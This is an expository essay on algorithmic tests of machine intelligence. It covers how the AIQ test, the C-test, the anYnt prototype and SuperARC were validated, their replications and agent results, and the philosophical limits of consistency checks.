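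The simple environment `,..#` reads the agent's action and returns it first as the reward and then as the observation. An agent that always chooses action 4 earns 100 every round. The program `-.,.#` subtracts 1 from an empty cell and writes the result, 4, as the reward before it reads the action, so the agent earns 100 every round whatever it does.

Most environments are much harder to interpret. Legg and Veness looked through various programs and found that those with fewer than five symbols were not very interesting, while many with 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible. This makes it hard to judge the test's content validity by reading through it, as a teacher might do with an exam.

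They expected different languages to favour different abilities. Environments based on lists would be more common in Lisp, a language designed for processing lists, and environments based on logical rules would be more common in Prolog. A machine with built-in three-dimensional space and elementary physics might resemble the real world better, but it would be much harder to build. They expected a simple machine to emphasise small mathematical and logical problems, like those in some IQ tests.

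### Where the test departs from Υ

Legg and Veness gave practicality priority over theoretical purity, so AIQ differs from Υ in several ways.

| | Υ | AIQ |
|---|---|---|
| Environments | All computable environments with bounded reward | A random sample of programs |
| Result in each environment | Expected reward | Reward in one actual run |
| Simplicity | Length of the shortest program | Length of every program that produces the environment |
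| Duration | No fixed length | A fixed number of rounds, usually with equal weight |
| Computing by the environment | No limit | At most 1,000 steps per round |
| Rewards | Never negative, with a total of at most 1 | Between −100 and 100 in each round |

The change in how rewards add up over time may matter most. Υ admits only environments whose total reward cannot exceed 1, but a tester cannot generally know whether a program will respect that limit. Legg and Veness considered shrinking the rewards by a fixed factor each round, but decided against it because this would give the least weight to the later rounds, when an agent has learned the most. They instead used a fixed number of equally weighted rounds, which means the tester decides how long agents have to learn. Υ includes environments with many different reward schedules, so no single episode length corresponds to it.

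The computing limit had less effect. About 90 percent of programs stayed within it, and raising it made no measurable difference to the scores. The test still excludes environments that need long calculations, but very few short programs seem to produce them.

Sampling error is also a practical problem, because halving it takes four times as many programs. Legg and Veness divided programs into groups by length and by the patterns of symbols they contained, and ran more programs from the groups where results varied most. They weighted each group's average by the group's true share of all programs, so the extra runs did not bias the score. In one test, programs of ten symbols or fewer made up almost 40 percent of the valid programs but only about 20 percent of those the software ran. To compare two versions of an agent, they gave both the same programs, so that neither got an easier set.

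### Why the random agent scores zero

An agent that chooses its actions at random scored zero, as expected. This result is almost guaranteed because the first bit of every program determines whether the software reverses the sign of the rewards, so in half of all programs each reward becomes a punishment of the same size.

In the program `-.,.#`, for example, every agent earns 100 per round in the normal version and −100 in the reversed one, so its average is zero. A random agent's rewards from the two versions cancel in every program, because it ignores rewards and behaves the same way when they are reversed.

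An agent that learns can do better. It discovers that action 4 gives the highest reward in `,..#` and that action 0 does in the reversed version, so it can earn close to 100 in both.

Alexander and Hutter use the same technique in their symmetric reference machines and credit it to Legg and Veness. As a baseline check, the random agent's score of zero shows that the software handles rewards correctly. It reveals little about the choice of environments, since a test made up only of `,..#` and its reverse would also give that agent zero.

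### The order of the agents

Legg and Veness compared six agents:

- Random gives every action the same chance.
- Freq records the average reward for each action, ignores the observations, and usually takes the action with the best record.
- Q(0) uses Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much future reward each action will bring after each observation.
- Q(λ) also gives credit for a reward to actions the agent took several rounds earlier.
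- HLQ(λ) works like Q(λ) but adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI is a practical approximation of AIXI.

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011) describe the last agent, MC-AIXI, in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*. AIXI considers every computable environment, while MC-AIXI considers only models that predict what comes next from a limited amount of recent history, called the context. Before each action, MC-AIXI simulates many possible futures and chooses the action that does best on average.

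With 100,000 rounds per environment, the agents scored in the expected order, from Random at the bottom to MC-AIXI at the top. Each agent except MC-AIXI ran in 10,000 sampled programs. MC-AIXI ran in fewer because it needs far more computing time, so its score is less precise.

This expected-order check is more informative than the random agent's zero, because the sign reversal does not determine how learning agents compare. But some steps in the order were unlikely to fail. Q(0) is a special case of Q(λ), and Legg and Veness reported each agent's score with the best settings they could find. If their search covered the settings that turn Q(λ) into Q(0), Q(λ) could not have scored noticeably lower than Q(0). The expectation that MC-AIXI would come first also comes partly from the theory behind the test, since AIXI maximises Υ.

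In shorter episodes all the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, while the others kept their order. Legg and Veness suggest that MC-AIXI's complex world model is slow to learn but ultimately the most powerful. They tried to modify the agent so that it would also do well in short episodes, but failed.

Their explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result. The reversal is also a practical example of the choice between an agent that learns quickly and one that explores for longer and eventually does better. The tester's choice of episode length determines which of the two AIQ ranks as more intelligent.

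### More planning and more memory

Legg and Veness also tested MC-AIXI with more resources, using 50,000 rounds per environment. Its score rose consistently as they increased the number of futures it simulated before each action. When they instead increased the length of the context it could use for predictions, the score rose at first but seemed to level off at a length of 8, although the margins of error were too wide to be sure.

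The planning result is good evidence that the score responds to something relevant. Only the amount of planning changed, so other differences between agents cannot explain the rise.

The context result is harder to interpret. Legg and Veness suggest that a longer context might help only in episodes of more than 50,000 rounds, because the agent needs more experience to use it. Alternatively, few of the sampled environments may reward a long memory, in which case the test would not distinguish well between agents that differ mainly in memory.

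### Changes to the settings

Legg and Veness then checked how stable the results were. They changed the number of symbols on the tape from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, which also changes the number of actions available to the agent. They also gave the agents longer observations and swapped the order in which programs return the reward and the observation. The results were qualitatively the same, though agents took longer to learn when they had more actions or observations. When later rewards counted for less, the results resembled those of shorter episodes.

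They concluded that AIQ had behaved sensibly, giving higher scores to the agents they expected to be more intelligent. In their view, experiments cannot confirm that an intelligence test, including AIQ, is correct, only that the theoretical model behaves as expected when approximated and that the approximation meets no insurmountable difficulty.

Legg and Veness were similarly cautious about the reference machine. They had accepted that problematic machines exist before Leike and Hutter proved that some distort the ranking completely. They were encouraged that the first machine they tried worked well, but called this a single data point. Their changes to its settings add little evidence, because every version still ran BF.

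### Vadinský's replication

Ondřej Vadinský repeated the experiments with newly generated programs in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018). He reports that most of the original results held up but that the number of actions mattered more than Legg and Veness had found.

Vadinský's *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System* (2016), a set of slides on the same work, compares each agent's best score with the original. In the table, a positive number means the agent scored higher in the replication. The figure after ± gives the confidence interval, so a larger difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

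| Agent | 1,000 rounds | 10,000 rounds | 100,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freq | −0.1 ± 0.6 | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| Q(0) | 0.0 ± 0.6 | −1.2 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| Q(λ) | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.7 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| HLQ(λ) | −0.5 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| MC-AIXI | 3.5 ± 1.8 | −0.1 ± 1.9 | −4.3 ± 1.8 |

For the four simpler agents, no difference at any episode length exceeded 1.4 points on a scale from −100 to 100. Several differences were statistically significant, all in the same direction, possibly because the new sample of programs was slightly harder, which would have lowered all the scores. The agents ranked in the same order by highest score as in the original.

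Compared with the original experiment, MC-AIXI scored higher in short episodes and lower in long ones. Vadinský did not know which settings Legg and Veness had used for it, so the difference may come from the settings rather than the test. The missing settings are a weakness in the original report, since MC-AIXI provided both the top score and the evidence about added resources.

### The effect of more actions

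Vadinský also repeated the changes to the tape. With 20 symbols, average scores differed significantly from those with 2, 5 or 10 symbols. Every agent except Freq tended to score lower as the number of actions grew, and MC-AIXI's scores fell the most. The agents' ranking also changed.

The change in order contradicts Legg and Veness's findings. The lower scores are consistent with them, since Legg and Veness also found that agents need longer to learn when they have more actions. Vadinský suggests that the agents' settings may have been too finely tuned for the five-symbol version. If so, some of the apparent differences in intelligence reflected how well the settings suited the test. New searches for the best settings at each tape size would help to separate the two explanations but would take a lot of computing time.

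Longer observations did not significantly affect average scores, as in the original, although MC-AIXI's rank changed. This stability could be a good sign, but it could also mean that observations do not matter much in many of the environments. In `,..#`, for example, the observation only repeats the action, so an agent loses nothing by ignoring it. Vadinský lists the role of observations as an open question about the test.

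### How much the settings of one agent matter

To find out how settings affect MC-AIXI, Vadinský ran 840 versions of it in the standard test. With 100,000 rounds, versions that looked only one round ahead averaged 39.8, while those that looked two to five rounds ahead averaged 49.5. The slide environment showed why planning ahead should help, and Vadinský's result supports this across a large sample of environments.

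A longer context did not have the same effect. Among the 576 versions that looked at least two rounds ahead and explored less as they gained experience, those with a context length of 8 averaged 51.9, while those with lengths of 16 and 32 averaged 50.0. Legg and Veness had suggested that longer contexts might help in longer episodes. Longer contexts did not help here with twice as many rounds, but they might in even longer episodes.

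The range of scores also makes it misleading to describe MC-AIXI's intelligence with a single number. Sixteen versions with a poor combination of settings averaged only 26.8. Vadinský found large differences between versions of the same agent but smaller ones between the best scores of different agents. An AIQ score therefore describes a program with particular settings, and comparing two methods is fair only if the search for good settings was equally thorough for both.

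### What the environments contain

Vadinský's 2018 dissertation, *An Analysis of the Presumptions of Intelligent Behaviour of Computer Systems*, examines the environment programs themselves. About 17 percent of them gave random rewards whatever the agent did. With the sign reversal, every agent's expected average reward in such programs is zero. These programs do not change the expected order of the agents, but they shrink the differences between them. As a result, no agent, not even AIXI, could score much above 83 on a sample of this kind.

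At least 74 percent of the programs contained some pointless code, even though the software was meant to remove it. Pointless code does not necessarily bias the score, because the theory behind the sampling counts every program that produces an environment, including the wasteful ones. But it slows the test and makes a program's length a poorer guide to its environment's complexity.

Vadinský wrote extensions that removed more of the pointless code and most of the programs with random rewards. Saving intermediate results cut testing time by 30 percent, and stopping once the scores had settled cut it further, by more than 40 percent. Another extension sets a minimum program length, which makes the test harder and its results less dependent on the reference machine.

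The minimum length excludes the shortest programs, which removes the environments that Υ weights most heavily. The revised test may separate agents better, but it estimates Υ less faithfully.

Despite these problems, Vadinský (2018), in *An Overview of Approaches Evaluating Intelligence of Artificial Systems*, judged AIQ the most suitable candidate at the time for a practical test of intelligence in artificial systems.

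### Tests of newer agents

Vadinský and students in Prague have since added newer agents to the test. For *Assessing Policy Optimization agents using Algorithmic IQ test* (2023), Zeman updated the software and added two neural-network agents, Vanilla Policy Gradient (VPG) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Both adjust their behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action as Q-learning does. *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) reports that with enough training both reached about the same maximum score as Q-learning. The differences were large in short episodes. VPG and PPO started lower than Q-learning, and PPO learned faster than VPG, as the researchers expected from earlier research.

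Numerical errors caused some of the low scores. According to the notes published with the code, xvado00's *AIQ-POA*, the errors occur in both agents, most likely because changing the agents' behaviour makes almost no difference to the reward in some environments. The errors noticeably lower the scores when the agents update their behaviour after every ten rounds, and they affect PPO more often than VPG. This is an example of Messick's second threat to validity, because an arithmetic fault lowers the score without reflecting how well the learning method works.

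Deep Q-learning replaces the table of estimates in ordinary Q-learning with a neural network. In the thesis *Vyhodnocení agentů hlubokého Q-učení pomocí testu algoritmického IQ* ("Evaluating deep Q-learning agents using an algorithmic IQ test", 2024), Dvořák tested two versions of deep Q-learning. Both ranked near the top, but neither scored significantly differently from ordinary Q-learning. This does not necessarily count against the test, because neural networks are most useful when there are too many situations to list in a table, and the standard AIQ test has only five possible observations. But it does suggest that the standard test is too small to show an advantage that matters in larger problems.

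Other results are mixed. Kurek, in *Evaluation of agent SARSA in the algorithmic IQ test* (2024), tested SARSA, a method that learns from the actions the agent takes, including exploratory ones. SARSA scored below Q-learning, as Kurek expected, and Kurek took this as support for the validity of AIQ. But SARSA(λ), which passes credit back to earlier actions, scored slightly below plain SARSA. Since SARSA(λ) includes SARSA as a special case, a thorough search of its settings should have found a score at least as high, apart from sampling error. The search may have been incomplete or the implementation faulty. Whatever the reason, it would be inconsistent to count the expected result in favour of the test and dismiss the unexpected one.

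Marek added the agent Dyna-Q to the test in the thesis *Implementace agenta Dyna-Q do testu algoritmického IQ* (2025) and found that Dyna-Q did better with fewer planning steps, whereas MC-AIXI had done better with more. The two agents plan differently. Dyna-Q uses its model of the environment to generate imaginary experience and learns from that as if it were real, so if the model is wrong, more planning may reinforce the error. Marek warns that the evaluation was limited and the finding may be incorrect, but it is still a reason not to assume that more planning will raise every agent's score.

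All of these are reinforcement learning agents, and it would be very difficult to give people the same test. A person who pressed one button per second would need almost 28 hours for a single episode of 100,000 rounds, and nearly 32 years without a break for 10,000 episodes. A shorter test with 100 environment programs and 1,000 rounds each would still take about 28 hours, and its margin of error would be roughly ten times as wide as with 10,000 programs. A language model that chose each action separately would have to make a billion choices in the full test. AIQ is universal in the sense that any agent could in principle take it, but the results so far compare only a narrow range of agents.

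### Difficulty instead of program length

A short program does not always make an easy environment, so AIQ's sampling does not control how hard the test is. Štipl's *Analýza obtížnosti prostředí v testu algoritmického IQ* (2026) measured the difficulty of AIQ environments by the effort of finding a solution. The measure, Levin complexity, accounts for both the length of a program that solves the environment and the program's running time.

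Štipl applied the difficulty measure to 5,715 environments and the results of 14 agents. Agents tended to do worse in environments rated as more difficult, but the correlation was only −0.23, so the measure accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in their results. Environments easier than the median determined 70 percent of the AIQ score. If all environments contributed equally, these easier environments would determine no more than half.

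Štipl therefore proposed a difficulty-adjusted score, d-AIQ, which gives equal weight to each of the 13 levels of difficulty found in the sample. Its scores differed significantly from AIQ scores. It also separated agents significantly better, but only with one of the two languages Štipl used for writing solutions. People who agree on how every agent performed in every environment can still have reason to keep the original weights if they accept Legg and Hutter's argument for favouring simple environments, or to prefer d-AIQ if they think that intelligence shows mainly in hard problems.

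## The C-test, the anYnt test and SuperARC: predicted and unexpected results

Legg and Veness expected the agents in the AIQ test to rank in a particular order, and in the longest runs they did. Other tests built on algorithmic complexity have had more varied results. For the C-test, researchers calculated in advance how hard each question should be, and people made more mistakes on the questions predicted to be harder. In the anYnt experiments, people did no better than a simple learning program, although the researchers had no doubt that people were more intelligent. Some of the best-known chatbots scored poorly on SuperARC.

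### Letter series with a calculated difficulty

Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado introduced the C-test in 1998, nine years before Legg and Hutter's paper on Υ. The test-taker sees the beginning of a series of letters and has to give the next one. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, reprints these questions:

| Calculated difficulty | Series | Answer | Rule |
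|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j | m | Move forward three letters each time |
| 12 | a, a, z, c, y, e, x | g | Alternate between a series that moves back one letter (a, z, y, x) and one that moves forward two (a, c, e) |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d | Repeat a block of four letters, one letter further on each time |

The rule for the hardest series works only if the series has a second b near the beginning, which gives the blocks c a b b, d b c c and e c d d. The published versions leave out that b, probably because of a misprint.

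The difficulty of a series is its Levin complexity, or Kt, which combines the length of a program with its running time:

Kt(x) = min [ l(p) + log₂ t(p) ]

Here p is any program that produces the series x, l(p) is its length in bits and t(p) is the number of steps it takes. Suppose a 9-bit program needs 1,024 steps to produce a series, and a 12-bit program needs only 16. The shorter program has a total of 9 + 10 = 19 and the longer one 12 + 4 = 16. If no other program does better, the series has a Kt of 16, although its Kolmogorov complexity is at most 9. Doubling the number of steps adds as much to the total as one more bit of length. A faster computer does not change Kt, because t(p) is measured in steps, not seconds.

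Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, Kt is computable. Once a search has found a program with a total of 16, it can drop any other program as soon as that program's total passes 16, even one that would never stop. The search can still take a very long time, and AIQ avoids it by sampling programs.

A series can usually continue in more than one way, so the designers also had to ensure that each question had one clearly best answer. Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, explain that the designers chose series for which every other rule that fit all the letters was clearly more complex than the simplest one. This made the answers less dependent on the reference machine, because a small change in program lengths could not turn the second-best rule into the best one, but they say that some dependence remained.

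The test score is the sum of the shares of correct answers at each level of difficulty. The designers could weight all levels equally or give the harder ones more weight, whereas Υ gives more weight to the easier ones.

### Why it matters that people's errors followed the calculation

When people took the C-test on series with difficulties from 7 to 14, their share of correct answers was related to the calculated difficulty. Their results also correlated with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *C-tests revisited*, calls these results preliminary and gives neither the number of participants nor a correlation coefficient. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues describe the correlation with IQ only as high. The results are encouraging, but it is hard to judge how strong they are.

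The match between calculated difficulty and errors is the more interesting result, because the prediction could easily have failed. An expected-order check in which adults should outscore small children is easier to pass, since even a test of vocabulary or hand strength would pass it. Eight levels of difficulty can be ordered in 40,320 ways, and the error rate rises at every step in only one of them. The human results do not have to follow that order perfectly to be informative.

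The prediction also came from the theory alone. Psychologists normally measure a question's difficulty by counting how many people get it wrong, but the designers of the C-test calculated it from programs. This is useful for a universal test because there is no population of machines on which to try out the questions. Calculating difficulty this way also provides some evidence about what causes the scores. If people make more mistakes when the rule is more complex, their scores probably depend on finding the rule, and not just on motivation or careful reading.

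Other theories could make the same prediction. In the questions above, someone who counted the separate patterns in each series would also rate the series of difficulty 12 as harder than the one of difficulty 9. To support Kt in particular, researchers would need series that are hard by Kt but easy by a simpler count, or the reverse.

The correlation with IQ is weaker support, because many IQ tests include letter series. People who are good at such series will tend to do well on both tests whether or not the theory behind the C-test is right.

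Even a perfect prediction of people's errors would not have shown that the C-test works for machines. The designers had planned to give it to other kinds of systems, but Sanghi and Dowe showed that a specialised program with a short list of rules for IQ questions could do well on questions like these. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the C-test was not universal, because it perhaps covered only part of intelligence and did not suit every kind of subject. The letters in the test also stay the same whatever the test-taker does, and Legg and Veness write in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the C-test cannot be a complete test of intelligence because the test-taker never has to explore.

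### Hard to describe or hard to solve

Difficulty is harder to define when the C-test is extended to environments in which the test-taker acts. In the C-test, the rule that generates a letter series is also the rule the test-taker has to find, so a single number describes the complexity of both the task and its solution. In an environment, the two can differ widely. For example, a computer game might have thousands of rules but give the highest possible reward to a player who holds down one button.

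Hernández-Orallo therefore disputes the common view that Υ generalises the C-test from letter series to environments. Υ weights an environment by its complexity, while the C-test grouped questions by the complexity of their solutions. He proposes instead to measure an environment's difficulty by the length of the shortest policy that does acceptably well in it. The single-button game then counts as easy. Štipl's difficulty-adjusted version of AIQ is based on a similar idea.

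This definition also lets the tester give every level of difficulty the same weight without the total becoming infinite. Suppose an agent is a program 80 bits long. It cannot do acceptably well in an environment of difficulty 90, because an 80-bit solution would make the difficulty 80 at most. The agent therefore fails at every level above 80, and those levels add nothing to its score. This argument no longer works if difficulty also counts running time, as Kt does, because a short program can solve a difficult environment by running for an enormous number of steps. The tester then has to limit the running time or give less weight to the highest levels.

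### From letters to environments

The anYnt project, funded by Spain's education ministry, tried to build an interactive test for people, animals and machines. It ran from September 2009 to December 2011, according to its *Anytime Universal Intelligence* web page. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) set out the theory in *Measuring universal intelligence*. They wanted a test for subjects of any kind, speed or level of intelligence. They called it an "anytime" test because the tester could stop at any moment and have an estimate, which would improve the longer the test ran.

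Such a test has to adapt to the subject. Insa Cabrera's master's thesis on the project's first experiments, *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (2011), gives the example of testing donkeys and people in mazes. If the tester adds one wall at a time, the mazes soon become hard enough to test a donkey, but a person would have to work through many more before reaching a challenging one. An adaptive test would move to harder mazes quickly when the subject did well.

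The theory also selects environments differently from Υ. With weights of 2^(−K), an environment with a complexity of 1 would come up in half of all draws, so a random sample would mostly repeat a few trivial environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also wanted to leave out environments that cannot distinguish between agents, such as those that give the same reward forever. They required that the agent's actions always be able to affect its rewards, which rules out the heaven-or-hell environments. Rewards range from −1 to 1 and are balanced so that a random agent averages zero. Legg and Veness adopted that baseline for AIQ.

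The project's first prototype, called Λone, is a chasing game. The player moves between coloured squares on a screen, and each square has links to some of the others. Two figures, Good and Evil, move by repeating a sequence such as 201210200, where each digit stands for one of the available moves and 0 means staying put. The player gains reward by landing on Good's square and loses reward by landing on Evil's. Nobody tells the player this, and the symbols do not show which figure is which. To do well, the player has to identify Good, learn its sequence and reach the right square when Good does.

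The prototype left out much of the theory. It did not adapt to the player, and Good and Evil never reacted to anything. It had seven exercises, which grew from three squares and 20 moves to nine squares and 80 moves. The whole test had 350 moves and took about 20 minutes.

The researchers first tried a similar game on programs alone, as Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2011), in *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test*, describe. They compared Q-learning, the standard method that Legg and Veness also tested, with three agents that do not learn:

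- A random agent.
- A follower, which moves to Good's square if it can reach it.
- An oracle, which can see where Good will go next.

In one environment with eight squares, the random agent earned an average of about 0 after 10,000 moves, the follower about 0.5, Q-learning about 0.625 and the oracle about 0.83. The researchers then tried many random environments and estimated the complexity of each by compressing a description of it. Q-learning earned less in more complex environments, while complexity hardly affected the other agents. We would expect this from the theory, since only Q-learning had to learn the sequence.

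### People against Q-learning

The next experiment compared people and a program on the same scale. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave the prototype to 20 doctoral students, researchers and teachers, aged 20 to 50, from a university department. They ran Q-learning separately on the same exercises.

| | People | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.237 | 0.259 |
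| Standard deviation | 0.150 | 0.122 |
| Correlation between complexity and reward | −0.257 | −0.444 |

Q-learning's small lead over humans was not statistically significant (p = 0.506). With only 20 people, the experiment cannot show that the two were equally good. But the researchers had expected people to be clearly better, and there was no sign of that.

As the theory predicted, both people and Q-learning earned significantly less in more complex environments, although complexity accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation in rewards for people and 20 percent for Q-learning. In separate analyses of each environment size, the relationship was significant at all seven sizes for Q-learning but at only two for people.

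The experiment therefore passed one consistency check and failed another. Knowing which tasks are harder for each kind of subject is not enough to compare the subjects with each other. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that a test may work for humans or for machines separately but not measure both on one scale.

### Duhem's problem

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment can never refute a hypothesis in isolation, because scientists need several assumptions to derive a prediction. If the prediction fails, at least one of the assumptions is false, but the experiment does not show which.

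Astronomers met this problem twice in the nineteenth century. When Uranus did not follow the path they had calculated from Newton's laws, they kept the laws, dropped the assumption that they knew all the planets, and found Neptune. Mercury's path did not fit either, and some astronomers again proposed an unknown planet, but nobody found it, and the error was in Newton's theory of gravity. Astronomers could not have known from the failed predictions alone that the two cases needed different solutions.

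The prediction that people would beat Q-learning also rested on several assumptions:

- **Theory:** intelligence is success across many environments, with simpler ones counting for more.
- **Approximation:** the seven exercises measure such success well enough in both people and programs.
- **Expectation:** people are more intelligent than Q-learning.

Cronbach and Meehl would have decided between these by looking at the other evidence for the test and the theory, but the anYnt researchers had very little of it.

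### Blaming the approximation

There is a good deal of evidence against the approximation. Insa Cabrera's thesis describes a questionnaire that the participants filled in after the test. Most had not understood how the game worked until about halfway through, and had mostly moved at random before then. By the time they understood it, the sequences were becoming long and hard to remember. Some participants said the colours of the squares had distracted them because they had looked for a link between colours and rewards. Q-learning received a list of which figures were on which squares, without the colours.

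Q-learning had other advantages. The researchers tried 400 combinations of its settings in 1,000 sessions each and used the best one. The exercises were also small enough for Q-learning to keep a table of every situation, since Good, Evil and the player can be in only 18 arrangements on three squares. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues add that the exercises were independent of each other, so people had little chance to apply what they learned in one to the next, something people are supposed to do better than simple learning algorithms.

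These explanations are plausible, but the researchers offered them after seeing the result. They could test the explanations by letting people practise until they understood the rules, and by making all the squares the same colour. If people then came out ahead, the problem would probably lie in the approximation. If they did not, the theory or the expectation would be harder to defend.

### Blaming the theory

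Insa-Cabrera and colleagues accepted that the simplifications mattered, but they suspected a deeper problem in the choice of environments. A distribution that strongly favours simple environments produces mostly simple patterns and is extremely unlikely to produce other agents that cooperate, compete or react in interesting ways. They wanted a distribution that would give more weight to social skills and to building on earlier knowledge. Υ uses the weighting they objected to, so if they are right, the problem is partly in the theory and a more accurate approximation would not remove it.

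The experiment is weak evidence for this view, because the prototype hardly used such a distribution. The researchers fixed the number of squares in advance and chose each move in Good's sequence uniformly at random from the available moves. A regular sequence such as 22222 was therefore no more likely than an irregular one such as 20121. Υ's weighting would make regular sequences more likely than irregular ones, at least when they were long.

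Legg and Veness instead suspected that people had no advantage because the environments had "a simple random pattern structure", which suits algorithms better than people. They also objected that the prototype differed greatly from Υ, since it did not draw its environments from a universal machine and used ordinary file compression to estimate complexity. By their explanation, the fault lies in the approximation rather than in Υ.

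Both groups therefore thought that the patterns had favoured the program, but they recommended opposite remedies. Legg and Veness wanted a test closer to Υ, while the anYnt researchers wanted to move away from Υ's weighting. Giving people a test closer to Υ would help to decide between the two remedies. AIQ is such a test, but many of its environments are programs that Legg and Veness themselves found incomprehensible, so it is far from obvious that people would do well.

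Another experiment in the thesis gives some support to the idea that social environments would help people. Insa Cabrera put several of the programs into the same game. The reward rules stayed the same, but Q-learning did worse because its table now had to include the positions of the other players. The follower and the oracle did as well as before. People might find it easier to ignore irrelevant players, or to learn from good ones, but no people took part in this experiment.

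### Blaming the expectation

The remaining possibility is that people are no better than Q-learning at what the test measures. The anYnt researchers did not take this seriously. They did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, and Insa Cabrera writes that they took human superiority for granted without needing any test.

They are probably right about intelligence in the ordinary sense, since the Q-learning program could only fill in a table. But the game removed nearly everything that people usually rely on, such as language and knowledge of how objects behave, and people may not be especially good at learning arbitrary sequences from scratch. Legg and Hutter had already allowed for such a result, and someone who accepts Υ as the definition of intelligence cannot dismiss it just because it sounds wrong.

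The researchers' confidence also limits what later versions of the test can show. Changing the environments until people won would have the same problem as choosing a reference machine to produce the expected ranking.

### SuperARC and the opposite choice

SuperARC, which Hector Zenil and colleagues presented in 2025, also produced a surprising result, but its designers drew a different kind of conclusion from it. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* reports that the designers tested language models including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen. The tasks included predicting and generating short sequences and solving inverse problems, which require working back from data to what produced them. The models generally failed to get beyond trivial "print" solutions.

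A print solution reproduces the data without explaining it. Given the series 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, a model could write a program that prints those five numbers. The program is correct for the data, but it cannot produce the next number. A program that starts with 2 and keeps doubling can continue the series, and it is much shorter when the series is long. A preference for print solutions therefore suggests that a model has stored the data without finding the rule.

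Zenil concluded that advanced chatbots can fail at fundamental abstraction and prediction. The anYnt researchers had blamed their test when its scores conflicted with what they believed about people and Q-learning, whereas Zenil trusted the test and lowered his estimate of the chatbots. Either choice can be reasonable, but Duhem's point applies to both, so a low score does not by itself show that the model is at fault.

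The length of the sequences is worth checking, because a print solution counts clearly against a model only if the sequence is long enough for a rule to be shorter than a copy on any reasonable reference machine. For a very short sequence such as 0110, the shortest program may be one that prints it, so a print solution would be correct by the standards of complexity theory. The choice of reference machine also matters most for short sequences.

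Another useful check would be to give the same tasks to a program that searches directly for short descriptions. Its success would show that the tasks are solvable, but not that the test measures intelligence, because a method built on the same theory as the test should do well on it, just as AIXI must have the highest Υ.

Zenil is also the founder of Oxford Immune Algorithmics, a company that King's College London describes as applying superintelligence to healthcare. This makes replication by other researchers more valuable, though it is no reason to reject the finding. They would also need to test newer models, since results from 2025 provide little evidence of what current ones can do. They could use the best feature of the C-test by publishing the calculated complexity of each sequence in advance, then checking whether the models make more errors as complexity increases.

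## How much passing many consistency checks can prove

Legg and Hutter compared testing for intelligence with testing a sequence of digits for randomness. After a sequence passes many tests, they write, we can say only that it "seems random with respect to our ability to detect patterns". Similarly, when a universal intelligence test passes many consistency checks, we can say only that it seems valid as far as our checks can detect. How much the passes prove depends less on their number than on what each check could have ruled out.

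### Randomness and its tests

This comparison uses a definition of randomness that the mathematician Per Martin-Löf published in 1966. Each of his tests checks for a feature that few random sequences would have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* gives the frequency of each digit as an example. Suppose 100 coin tosses give 65 heads. Only about 1 in 280 runs of 100 fair tosses are that far from 50 heads, so a test would reject this run at a level of 1/256 but not at the stricter level of 1/512. A test rejects an infinite sequence if, at every level, however strict, it rejects some opening stretch of the sequence. A sequence is random in Martin-Löf's sense if no test that a computer could carry out rejects it.

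Martin-Löf proved that one universal test for randomness can replace all the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if a sequence should be rejected at some level, an effective procedure can establish this. But no finite amount of checking can establish that an infinite sequence is random, because endless zeros could follow any opening stretch, however irregular.

The Mersenne Twister passes most statistical tests of randomness, but its output is not random by Martin-Löf's definition. Makoto Matsumoto and Takuji Nishimura developed this program in 1997, and Python and many other systems have used it as their standard random number generator. A short program and a starting state of 19,937 bits determine every number it will ever produce. Anyone who sees 624 numbers in a row can work out the state and predict all later numbers.

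*It Is High Time We Let Go Of The Mersenne Twister* (Vigna, 2019) explains why that generator fails two of these tests. It belongs to a family of generators that use a simple kind of linear arithmetic, and the designers of both tests knew how such generators work. Some experts considered the failures harmless. Vigna disagrees, giving the example of a mathematician who fills grids of 1,024 by 1,024 cells with random 0s and 1s, calculates a standard polynomial from each grid, and counts its odd coefficients. The count should average about 512. It averaged 512.9 with a generator of cryptographic strength, but 319.4 with a small version of the Mersenne Twister. A mathematician who trusted the generator might look for a theorem to explain the low count.

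Another flaw came to light nearly three decades after the program appeared. Schumacher, Nishimura and Matsumoto (2025), in *Some Patterns of Duplications in the outputs of Mersenne Twister*, used a test that counts how many numbers a generator produces before one repeats. Testers normally average 100 of these counts, but Schumacher collected 100 billion and looked at how often each count occurred. A count of 623 occurred about 40 times as often as it should have. By a rough calculation, that was still less than once in 100,000 runs, too rare to have much effect on an average. Nishimura and Matsumoto, the program's inventors, then helped prove a theorem that explains the excess.

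An AIQ score is also an average over thousands of programs, so a check of the score alone could miss a fault in one kind of environment. The Mersenne Twister's history suggests a better kind of check. Researchers found several of its flaws because they had a specific idea of how a generator might fail. For an intelligence test, the equivalent is to try to build an agent that scores well without being intelligent, as Sanghi and Dowe did for IQ tests.

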